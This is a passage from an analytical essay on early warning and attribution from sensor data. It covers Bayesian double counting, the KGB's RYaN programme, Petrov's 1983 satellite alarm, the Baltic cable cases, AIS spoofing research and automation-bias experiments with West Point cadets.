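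Double counting is a related problem, in which one observation enters the calculation more than once. Suppose a ship sends its assessment of an aircraft to a command centre, which merges it with other data and sends the result back. If the ship's software treats the result as new evidence, it counts the ship's own radar observation twice. If this happens again, it counts the observation a third time, and the displayed probability will have risen from 1.3% to 70% without any new observation of the aircraft.

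The remedy is to remove whatever two reports have in common. If report A multiplies the odds by *L*(A), report B by *L*(B), and the data they share by *L*(shared), the correct multiplier for the two together is

*L*(A) × *L*(B) / *L*(shared)

provided that the rest of their data are independent. When both reports come from the same radar observation, this is 13.3 × 13.3 / 13.3, so the second report adds nothing. The software can only do this if each report carries a record of where its data came from. An intelligence summary in plain English usually doesn't, and a language model that reads five summaries of one intercept may treat them as five sources.

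### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose engineers raise the alarm threshold until the software flags six of the ten attackers and only 0.1% of harmless tracks. The software then produces 16 alarms, of which 6 are real, so each alarm is 38% likely to be right. It misses the other four attackers. To make half the alarms real while still catching 93% of attackers, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 7% to just under 0.1%.

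The right setting depends on what happens after an alarm. If acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, and acting on a real one prevents harm *H*, then acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real. If sending a patrol costs one unit and a successful attack would cost 1,000, a patrol is worth sending at any probability above 0.1%. Even the 1.3% alarm passes, provided that the unit has enough patrols to investigate 24 alarms a day. Firing is different because the aircraft may be an airliner. If shooting it down by mistake would do three times the harm that a real attack would, the threshold is 75%, and even three independent sensors would not be enough. Nobody can measure such harms precisely, and the law restricts firing whatever the sums show, but the formula explains why one false-alarm rate cannot be acceptable for both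 decisions.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed much the same reasoning for intelligence estimates in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), after reviewing how American analysts had interpreted Soviet fears of a nuclear attack in the early 1980s. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible scenario and give it two weights, one for its probability and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

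### RYaN and the computer model of American intentions

In May 1981, the leaders of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told senior officers to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme, called RYaN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", involved a computer model of the balance of power and a long list of indicators for agents to watch.

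The board's report describes the model, which it calls VRYAN. The model contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviet Union thought had decided the Second World War. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60 and preferred 70. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45, close to the critical threshold of 40.

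The score measured capability. The KGB inferred intent from it by assuming that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The inputs included the Soviet state budget, labour pool and currency reserves, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the score closer to a warning even if nothing had changed in Washington. The weights also couldn't be learned from past attacks, because the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

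*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains East German and Soviet documents that list the indicators, along with commentaries. By 1986 there were 292 indicators. Agents were to watch the White House car park and blood banks, and to report mass slaughter of cattle or unusual treatment of important papers at the US National Archives. East German intelligence said it could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. If each of those had a 2% chance of appearing in a month when nobody was planning a war, four or five would typically appear each month.

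Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign that the KGB or its East German partners had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights or decided how many would amount to a warning. This seems to contradict the board's account of 40,000 weighted elements. The most likely explanation is that the weights belonged to the balance-of-power model, but the surviving documents do not show whether it is correct.

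The reporting system also encouraged a form of double counting. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said Moscow required its officers abroad to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Headquarters could then mistake the effects of its own instructions for evidence about the United States. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered the programme differently. He recalled it as window dressing, with regular reports that no country intended to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

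RYaN's influence is disputed, especially in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. The board found that the Soviet Union raised the alert level of air forces in East Germany and Poland, and concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an attack. The National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified documents, defends this reading and rejects the idea that the episode was a "non crisis".

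In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYaN was still a research project at the time. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise.

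Miles has the better evidence on whether Soviet leaders considered striking first, since the board relied heavily on Western intelligence and found no Politburo contingency plans based on the model. His evidence does not rule out fear at lower levels or a precautionary alert by local commanders. Most KGB files remain closed, so historians can't count how many RYaN reports warned of an attack and how many were reassuring.

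American analysts had to judge whether the Soviet fear was real. In 1984, they stated firmly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board criticised them for explaining away facts that did not fit, much as the naval officers in Liebhaber and Feher's studies explained away unexpected cues.

### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. None of them had happened. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the best technical account.

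The satellites detected missiles by the infrared light from their exhaust. Soviet engineers had placed them to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, through more of the atmosphere, which absorbs much of the sunlight reflected from clouds. That night, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana happened to line up. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. This is an inference, but it fits the geometry and the changes the Soviet Union made afterwards.

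All five launch reports came from one satellite facing the same reflected sunlight, so the later reports added little to the first. Ground radar could provide an independent check because it would detect any warheads themselves, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. But radar gave only about 15 minutes' warning, and the Soviet Union had built the satellites to extend this to about 30. Waiting for the radar meant giving up much of that extra time.

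Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. In Bayesian terms, he judged five launches much less likely in a real first strike than in a malfunction. This reasoning was sound for the attack he had in mind, but it could have failed against an enemy who began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He also distrusted the new satellites, which meant he thought they were prone to false alarms. The decision to launch rested with a few political leaders, so Petrov was not the last safeguard, but the board estimated that in most circumstances they might have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response.

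The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that the missile fields were always visible from two very different angles. Sunlight that reflects into one sensor cannot reflect into the other at the same time. The second satellite was therefore a much better check than one in a similar orbit would have been, although faulty ground software could still affect both.

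No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every alarm raised by a system that warns of such attacks has been false. How often these systems would miss a real attack cannot be estimated from the record.

### Forecasting frequent attacks in Afghanistan

Warnings should be more reliable when attacks are common. From 2019, US forces in Afghanistan developed Raven Sentry, software that estimated the risk of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. The team trained it on records of past attacks, and its inputs included weather, calendar events, news, social media and commercial satellite images. Thomas Spahr of the US Army War College reported in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that by October 2020 the software was about 70% accurate, which was similar to human analysts, and that it worked much faster than they did.

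If this means that an attack followed 70% of its most confident warnings, then 30% of those warnings were false, a far smaller share than in the example of the 10,000 tracks. Much of the difference could come from a higher base rate of attacks. In a province where insurgents attack in six weeks out of ten, a forecaster who predicts an attack every week will be right 60% of the time without any data. A fair test of the software would compare it with such a forecaster for the same places and periods, and also count the attacks that came without a warning.

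Responding to a correct warning can make it look false. If a commander reinforces a district centre and the insurgents call off their attack, the records will show a false alarm, as they would if pilots turned back when a ship's radar locked on. The project ended with the American withdrawal in August 2021, before anyone could test it over a longer period.

### The warning of Russia's invasion in 2022

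Before Russia invaded Ukraine, its military buildup was not hard to detect. According to War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022), US officials believed in December 2021 that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops near the border and could raise this to 175,000. They also believed Russia had arranged the deployments to obscure its intentions. British officials grew more concerned when important units did not return to base after a large Russian exercise.

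The CIA and Britain's MI6 correctly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while other European services did not believe it would happen, according to a Guardian account reprinted by the Taipei Times (2026). The Guardian based the account on interviews with more than 100 intelligence, military and political insiders. NDTV, summarising the account, reports that the two agencies sent formal assessments to Kyiv as early as October 2021, and that President Zelensky remained sceptical.

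Bayes' rule shows how two intelligence services could see the same troops, calculate correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose such a build-up is ten times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff. A service that began with a 30% probability of invasion would raise it to 81%, while one that began with 2% would reach only 17%. A low starting probability had some support, because Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then announced a withdrawal. More satellite pictures of the same camps would not have resolved the disagreement, because the services already agreed that the troops were there.

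The Americans and British also had detailed information about the Kremlin's war plans, which, unlike troop numbers, could distinguish an invasion from a bluff. Their allies had to decide how far to trust this information, often without seeing how the agencies had obtained it. The operator of a fusion system would have to make the same judgment when entering an ally's report, and the reliability rating the operator chooses may decide the result.

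*Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, judged that the warning system had performed well. The CIA and MI6 were right that Russia intended to invade, but they overestimated its capability and wrongly expected it to win quickly. One correct warning is also little evidence of how often such warnings are false. To estimate that rate, researchers would also have to check what the same agencies predicted during build-ups that ended without a war.

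### Can a warning cause the attack it predicts?

Supporters of earlier warning argue that it gives governments time to prevent a war, or at least to prepare. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) explains that the Biden administration published Russia's plans in the hope of deterring or disrupting the invasion. Publishing them did not deter Russia, but the warning gave Western governments time to arm and train Ukrainian forces. The warning was also fairly safe to act on. If it had been wrong, the United States would have lost credibility, but nobody would have fired at Russia because of it.

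Software could also help leaders notice that an opponent is afraid. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes make this case in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs edited by Erskine. They want leaders to consider that the other side may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They think AI could find evidence of this in past and current data that analysts might overlook. They support this with thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, which show how such a system might help but not how often it would be right.

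The opposing argument is that a state may respond to a warning by doing something that looks like preparation for an attack. It might disperse its bombers or send submarines to sea, and the other side's warning system would register both. Suppose each alert provokes an alert on the other side with probability *r*. One false alarm then leads on average to

1 / (1 − *r*)

alerts in total, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. A real crisis would not have a constant *r*, but the formula shows why restraint matters as much as the sensors. During Able Archer, American officers saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing in response. The board thought this was the right decision, but found that they had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.

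A false warning is most dangerous if a government plans to strike first when warned of an attack. According to a CIA study of the 1983 war scare, Soviet leaders wanted RYaN for this purpose more than for retaliation. Miles found no sign that they considered a first strike during the exercise. If the CIA study is right about RYaN's purpose, a false alarm at the wrong moment could have started a war.

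States could keep some of the benefits of AI-assisted warning by restricting what a warning can trigger. Benjamin Zala, another contributor to Erskine's collection, recommends using it for tasks such as calculating how to evade an incoming attack, and using pattern recognition to check compliance with arms-control agreements. He adds that better detection of anomalies could make a state more confident that its forces would survive a first strike, which would give it less reason to act in haste. Using warnings for evasion fits the earlier formula, because evading after a false alarm does much less harm than firing. Evasion can still alarm an opponent if it sees nuclear forces being moved.

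The two arguments apply to different time scales. Governments with months of warning can seek more evidence, talk to the other side and reverse most of their precautions, but they can do little of this in minutes. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster software would leave governments more time once they had checked its output. The evidence for early warning is therefore strongest for slow military build-ups and weakest for missile launches.

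### The records that would settle it

The false-alarm rate for aircraft and ships can be measured if the operators of a warning system log every track it assesses, including those it does not flag, with the probability it gave at the time and the outcome. They would also have to record what the defenders did, so that researchers could tell false alarms from attacks that a response had deterred. Logging each sensor's output separately would show how often two sensors make the same mistake.

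If a system raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases, testers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 / *n*. To show that the rate is low enough for half the alarms in the opening example to be real, they would need about 3,200 harmless tracks with no false alarms. The network in the example would collect that many in ten days. As in the blind test on real encounters, the sample would have to include enough harmless tracks that look threatening.

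Troop build-ups are too rare to measure a system's false-alarm rate precisely. If the system raised no false alarms during twenty harmless build-ups, that would show only that the rate is probably below about 15%. A useful study would list all the large build-ups since satellites could observe them, including those that did not lead to an attack, and compare the forecasts that several governments made before the outcome was known. Many of these forecasts exist, but they are secret.

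Historians need matching timelines from both sides to find out whether warnings calm crises or make them worse. These would show when each government received a warning, what it did next and how the other side interpreted the response. The board admitted that it had not systematically compared American military activity with Soviet reactions in the early 1980s, and thought that doing so would be very useful. The Soviet half of the comparison would have to come from Moscow, and no RYaN report from November 1983 has yet become public. Such a report could show whether the KGB told its leaders that Able Archer was an exercise or a possible attack.

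## Can an act be attributed from sensor evidence?

A warning concerns something that may never happen. Attribution begins after the event, when a cable has failed or an airport has closed and investigators want to know who caused it. They have four questions to answer:

1. Which object did it?
2. Who was operating that object?
3. Did they do it deliberately?
4. Did a state direct them?

Sensors are best at answering the first question and often help with the second. The answer to the third depends on what people knew and wanted, and the answer to the fourth depends on what someone told them, perhaps weeks earlier in another country.

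A firm answer to the first question can make the later ones look firmer than they are. Suppose investigators are 99% sure which ship damaged a cable and, if they are right, 98% sure who was running it. They think it 60% likely that the crew acted deliberately and, if so, 30% likely that a state had asked them to. The probability that all four answers are right is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 0.17

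A headline that a state's ship "cut the cable" would rest mostly on the 99%.

### Placing a ship over a cable

The cable provides the first evidence. Its operator knows when the signal failed and can find the break by sending a pulse of light down the fibre and timing the echo. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

distance to the break = 200,000 × *t* / 2

where *t* is the delay in seconds. An echo after 0.0004 seconds puts the break 40 kilometres from the station.

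Investigators then look for ships that were there at the time. Large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity, position, speed and course. A ship at 10 knots covers about 900 metres in three minutes, so even infrequent reports usually show which ships crossed the cable as it failed.

Radar satellites can help check AIS reports because they detect steel hulls at night and through cloud. Each hull appears in the image as an unidentified bright shape, which analysts try to match to an AIS report. If a hull has no matching report, the ship's transponder may be off, while a report with no matching hull may give a false position. But a satellite passes over any one place only occasionally, so it may have been elsewhere when the cable broke.

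The strongest evidence linking a ship to cable damage is often on the seabed, where a dragged anchor leaves marks that a survey ship can follow. The tanker Eagle S damaged five cables in the Gulf of Finland on 25 December 2024. Its anchor came off the chain as the crew hauled it in, and investigators later found it on the seabed, according to the charges in *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025). The ship's speed and engine revolutions had also dropped. In Nausner and Hubner's terms, the anchor is much closer to direct evidence than the drop in speed, which is only indicative because engine trouble or bad weather can also slow a ship.

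### Nordic Warden and the scoring of ships

In January 2025, soon after the Eagle S incident, the Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF), a group of ten northern European countries led by Britain, activated a warning system called Nordic Warden. The JEF had first used the name for a month of sea and air patrols in June 2024 (Joint Expeditionary Force, 2024).

The UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats* describes a system that uses AI to assess AIS and other data, and calculates the risk posed by each ship that enters one of 22 areas of interest. If the system identifies a possible risk, it tracks the ship in real time and warns the JEF countries and NATO. Staff have also registered ships from the "shadow fleet" that Russia uses to get around sanctions, so that the system can monitor them closely.

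The announcement does not give the formula or a false-alarm rate. A score of this kind could combine a ship's behaviour, such as unexplained slowing over a cable, with its background, such as its owner and past voyages. Registering a ship in advance has much the same effect as raising the prior probability that it is a threat. This is a sensible way to decide where to send a patrol boat, but investigators should not later treat the score as new evidence against the ship, because they would be counting its reputation twice, once in the score and once in their own suspicions.

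A watch list can also miss ships. The Newnew Polar Bear, the Yi Peng 3 and the Fitburg, three of the vessels in the best-known Baltic cases, were not oil tankers, so a list of tankers that evade sanctions would not have included them. The system would have had to detect them from their behaviour.

Britain's defence secretary said Nordic Warden would guard against both sabotage and "extreme negligence". The system can do this without judging intent because a dragging anchor threatens a cable either way. Coaker (2026), in *Seas and Oceans*, told the House of Lords that Britain later handed the system over to NATO's Baltic Sentry mission. UNITED24 Media reports NATO's claim that response times have dropped from 17 hours to one, and takes this as a sign that deterrence is working. A faster response could limit the damage from an anchor, but it is weaker evidence of deterrence because nobody knows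 how many of the earlier incidents were deliberate.

### Two dragged anchors

The Eagle S damaged the EstLink 2 power cable at about 12:26 pm. Finnish authorities called the ship at 3:20 pm, and its officers replied that both anchors were up and secured. Between 6:04 and 6:44 pm, the ship damaged four telecommunications cables. It had dragged an anchor for about 90 kilometres.

Prosecutors argued that the captain and two other officers knew the anchor equipment was in poor repair and must have expected it to fail. They did not claim that the officers had set out to cut cables. The officers said they had not known about the anchor. Two of them said they had been told that mechanical problems caused the loss of speed and had no reason to doubt it.

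The Helsinki District Court found that the mechanism securing the anchor of the tanker Eagle S had failed, so it treated the case as an "incident of navigation" under the law of the sea (*District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S*, 2025). This meant that only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute, and the court dismissed the charges. An appeal court overturned this decision on 27 August 2026 (Conradi and Bräysy, *The Eagle S case*, 2026). If the ruling stands, it would affect when states can prosecute damage to cables in international waters, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*.

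The cargo ship Fitburg dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometres across the same gulf on 31 December 2025. It passed over nine cables and a gas pipeline, and damaged two telecommunications cables. On 5 November 2026, the Helsinki court sentenced the Russian captain to three years and six months in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain to two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

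The Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that the crew had secured the anchor before leaving St Petersburg and that its lock was working, so it probably had not fallen by itself. Drag marks extended towards the Russian maritime boundary, and the court found that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. The judges concluded that the captain and boatswain knew it was dragging and let the voyage continue. The boatswain also helped keep the ship dragging it for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact.

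The voyages of the Eagle S and the Fitburg would have looked much alike on a screen. Each ship left a Russian port, dragged an anchor for many kilometres and kept going after the authorities called. If such a track is about as likely in an accident as in sabotage, it barely changes the odds that the act was sabotage. Investigators had to board the ships to learn the clearest difference, which was that the equipment on deck was worn out on the Eagle S and working on the Fitburg.

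"Intentional" also has a narrower meaning in court than in military planning. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian captain among 2 crew found guilty by Finnish court* (2026) reports that the indictment did not accuse the captain of ordering anyone to lower the anchor. The court could convict him because he knew about the danger and carried on, without establishing why, but a planner who wants to know whether Russia is attacking Finland's cables needs to know why he carried on.

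The reported findings also leave open whether a state directed the Baltic incidents. ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, cites reports that Russian intelligence agencies outsource sabotage to criminals in a "gig economy", and says this has fed suspicion about the incidents. Sensors would find little evidence of state direction if the saboteur were a paid intermediary. The Associated Press has tracked around 200 incidents of sabotage and other malign activity in Europe that Western officials blame on Russia. This history is a reason to investigate, but it can lead to circular reasoning. If officials blamed Russia for some earlier incidents because they fitted a pattern, the pattern is weaker evidence about the next incident than it would be if all 200 had been attributed independently.

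In some cases, investigators cannot determine whether an act was deliberate. After two Baltic cables broke in November 2024, they had tracking data showing that the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese bulk carrier, had crossed both. Swedish investigators boarded the ship a month later, but only as observers of a Chinese inspection, and concluded that they could not tell whether the crew had dropped the anchor on purpose.

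### Innocent ships in impossible places

These cases depend partly on AIS, which broadcasts whatever position the ship's GPS receiver has calculated. In GPS spoofing, a transmitter sends counterfeit GPS signals that are stronger than the real ones. Receivers in the area then calculate a false position, and the ships broadcast it without their crews intending to deceive anyone.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for it in the reports of more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They first examined each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicted the next position on the assumption that the ship would hold its course and speed. The software flagged a report if it

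- was more than 5 kilometres from the prediction,
- implied a speed above 60 knots, or
- put the ship on land.

An anomaly episode began when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window broke one of these rules, and ended after two hours without a violation. The software found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes.

A broken transponder can also produce impossible positions, so in the second stage the team looked for ships that had moved together. For each episode, the software drew a line from the last good position before it to the first good position after it. It then searched for places where several ships' lines crossed close together, which left 31 persistent zones. To check the method, the team ran it on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. It flagged less than 0.1% of vessels in the typical port and no more than 1% in any port.

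Raymaker and colleagues grade the evidence for spoofing in each zone:

| Grade | Zones | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | Distinctive pattern, plus support from outside the data | Circles in the Black Sea |
| Newly identified | 9 | Distinctive pattern only | Simultaneous jumps by almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico |
| Suggestive | 9 | Several ships affected, but a less distinctive pattern | Inland rivers in China and Russia |

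Among the corroborated zones, the support is stronger for Port Sudan than for the Strait of Hormuz. Near Port Sudan, false tracks followed the same latitude, to five decimal places, as the container ship MSC Antonia reported before it ran aground months later. For the Strait of Hormuz, the support consists of Iranian interference before the study and wartime disruption a year after it, neither of which shows what happened during the study.

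All five zones in the North Sea and Baltic are in the middle group, so the pattern is the only evidence of spoofing there. One of the five was brief and irregularly shaped, and might fit better in the weakest group.

The victims included the cruise ship Astoria Grande, which seemed to sail in circles off Sochi while on its normal route. Dozens of ships in the eastern Mediterranean appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. A ship's reported position at an airport is obviously false, but software that looks for loitering might well flag a ship that seems to be circling.

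Smaller errors are more dangerous for attribution. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores displacements of less than 5 kilometres and any that affect only one ship. A false position 3 kilometres from the true one could make an innocent ship appear to be over a broken cable, or the guilty one appear to be away from it, without being flagged.

Some crews falsify their own positions. The sanctioned tanker Hyperion appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while other ships in the same waters reported their positions normally, which suggests that the cause was on board. A tanker that stops broadcasting its position attracts attention from insurers and ports, so broadcasting a false one may be safer. Raymaker and colleagues find that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably falsified their positions, depending on how strictly they count.

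AIS records do not show who was behind the regional spoofing, because they contain the position a receiver calculated, not the signal it received. The researchers suspect air defences off Gaza because the false positions there peaked when the fighting did, but they present this as a hypothesis. Confirming it would take measurements of the radio signal or an account from the operators.

### Searching for ships that go silent

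Other ships switch off AIS altogether. Bavikadi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sea-cret Agents*, cite an average of 800,000 "dark activity" events a month between 2020 and 2022, so a silent transponder alone is weak evidence of sabotage.

Most machine-learning methods predict a ship's path accurately for no more than about an hour. Bavikadi and colleagues instead use abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete observations to the explanation that fits them best. Their software learns rules from past voyages about how ships normally behave, including changes of speed and course, stops, and visits to ports. It takes the known part of a voyage and a list of regions where the ship could have gone. For each region, it scores how normal the whole voyage would be if the ship had gone there. It returns the regions with the highest scores.

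When the search area was limited to 30 square kilometres, this method's recall (the share of true locations it found) was 157% higher than that of the machine-learning methods. It could also be trained on a single voyage, though its precision was then 0.62, so roughly four in ten of its positive predictions were wrong.

The true paths in these tests came from AIS records, so the ships were transmitting during the part of the voyage that the software had to guess. A crew that switches off its transponder to damage a cable may behave less normally, and the method favours normal behaviour. It is a good way to choose where to point a satellite or send an aircraft, but it cannot show that a silent ship was over a cable. A court should therefore not treat a highly ranked region as a sighting.

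### Tampering with the evidence

Attribution software is also vulnerable to manipulated inputs, such as false positions and borrowed ship identities, and to data poisoning. Training data can also be corrupted by accident. For example, a model trained on months of uncorrected tracks from the Black Sea may wrongly learn that ships there often sail in circles.

The best protection against falsified sensor data is evidence that the same adversary could not easily alter. Falsifying GPS signals does not change a radar image or the marks on the seabed. In the Eagle S case, prosecutors also had the ship's voyage recorder data, transcripts of radio calls, WhatsApp messages, weather reports and an inspection of the anchor equipment, and no single deception could have produced all of these.

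### Drones over airports and bases

A small drone may leave no track, crew or wreckage for investigators to examine. On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for almost four hours after sightings of two or three large drones. Danish police said the drones had come from several directions and switched their lights on and off. They concluded from the drones' number, size and flight patterns that a "capable" operator was responsible. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure so far and said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. In the following weeks, police did not recover a drone or name an operator.

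The police conclusion concerns the second question but does little to answer it, because criminals, activists and skilled hobbyists can also be capable operators. A drone flying where it shouldn't doesn't necessarily belong to a hostile state. Oslo's airport closed on the same night, and police there arrested two foreign nationals for flying a drone over a restricted area in the city.

More reports followed from Danish bases, Munich Airport and, in November, Belgian airports and bases. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany suspected that Russia was behind a substantial share of the flights over its territory. In many such sightings, there may have been no drone at all. Small drones are hard to tell from birds on radar, and at night a distant aircraft can look like a nearby drone. Publicity also makes people watch the sky, so reports can increase even if the number of drones does not.

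Events in Poland two weeks before Copenhagen were much clearer. About 20 drones crossed the border during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down, and the wreckage showed that the drones were Russian models. This answered the first question and, for practical purposes, the second.

Poland and Russia still disagreed about the third. Poland's foreign minister said the incursion was deliberate, Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Jamming can divert many drones at once, just as spoofing displaces many ships, so 20 drones entering Poland is weaker evidence of intent than it would be if each drone had to go off course independently.

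### How much proof each response needs

Waiting to respond can allow more damage. In the Eagle S case, four of the five cables broke after the authorities had called the ship, the first of those four 2 hours and 44 minutes after the call. Evidence can also disappear, because a ship sails on and its crew can repair a lock or agree on a story. Governments that wait for a final judgment may take years to respond, and by then a penalty may no longer deter anyone.

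The argument for waiting is that first impressions can be wrong. Many people suspected sabotage when the Eagle S cut cables, but prosecutors did not allege it and the court found that worn equipment had failed. The shipping company also submitted a news report that Sweden had judged another cable break to be an accident. A government that has publicly accused another of an attack will find it hard to withdraw the accusation, and the accused government may already have retaliated.

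These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. A coastguard needs to answer only the first question before making a ship raise its anchor, and a mistake costs little. The owners of EstLink 2 claimed about €55 million for repairs and another €50 million in lost earnings. If an unnecessary inspection costs €100,000 and a timely one prevents €50 million in damage, the earlier formula justifies an inspection at any probability above 0.2%. The law may still limit what a coastguard can do to a foreign ship outside its territorial waters.

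The standards below for damages and prison are common in law, although the wording differs between countries. The others are a matter of prudence.

| Response | What somebody has to establish | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Call the ship or send a patrol | Something unusual is happening near a cable | One credible alert |
| Make the ship stop and check its anchor | This ship may be causing damage | Reasonable suspicion, if possible from two independent sources |
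| Make the owner pay for repairs | The ship caused the damage and the owner is liable | More likely than not |
| Imprison members of the crew | Particular people acted with the knowledge or intent that the offence requires | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Accuse or sanction a government | A state directed the act | High confidence, with evidence of orders, payment or control |
| Use force against a state | A state is responsible for an armed attack | Close to certainty, and force must also be necessary and proportionate |

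Faster sensors help most with the first two rows of the table, while the last two require intercepted messages, bank records or witnesses. In the Fitburg case, Finland had the ship, the crew, the anchor and the drag marks. Ten months later, a court convicted two men of sabotage, but the reported findings do not identify who lowered the anchor.

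## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A wrong label, such as "bomber" on an airliner, does harm only if somebody acts on it, so armed forces rely on people to notice the machine's errors in time. Psychologists have studied how well people do this in experiments since the 1990s, at first mainly in aviation and healthcare. They have found that people make avoidable mistakes by following a machine's wrong advice, and that they also ignore correct advice.

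Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made the classic statement of the first problem in 1999. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes their argument that people who receive automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone overlooks a danger that the machine did not flag.

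*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, then judged ten more under time pressure, with some features hidden. After each answer, most received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

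How often people changed their answers after receiving AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and dropped to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The rates therefore measure how often people follow AI advice, and people who rarely follow it will also reject good advice.

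### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, and separated good advice from bad. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice.

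| Outcome | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice | 731 (45.9%) | 267 (51.7%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues also report rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. These rates are higher than those in the table because they count only rounds with wrong advice, while the table counts all rounds. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, and nobody could make this mistake in the others, so leaving them out roughly doubles the rates.

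Even the higher rates may understate how easily wrong advice sways people, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the total in the table is almost exactly what one would expect without that limit. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there would be about 519 advised rounds.

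During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate, cadets abandoned roughly 11% of the correct answers that the AI contradicted, and the public 35%. On this rough estimate, the cadets' advantage would be larger than the published figures show.

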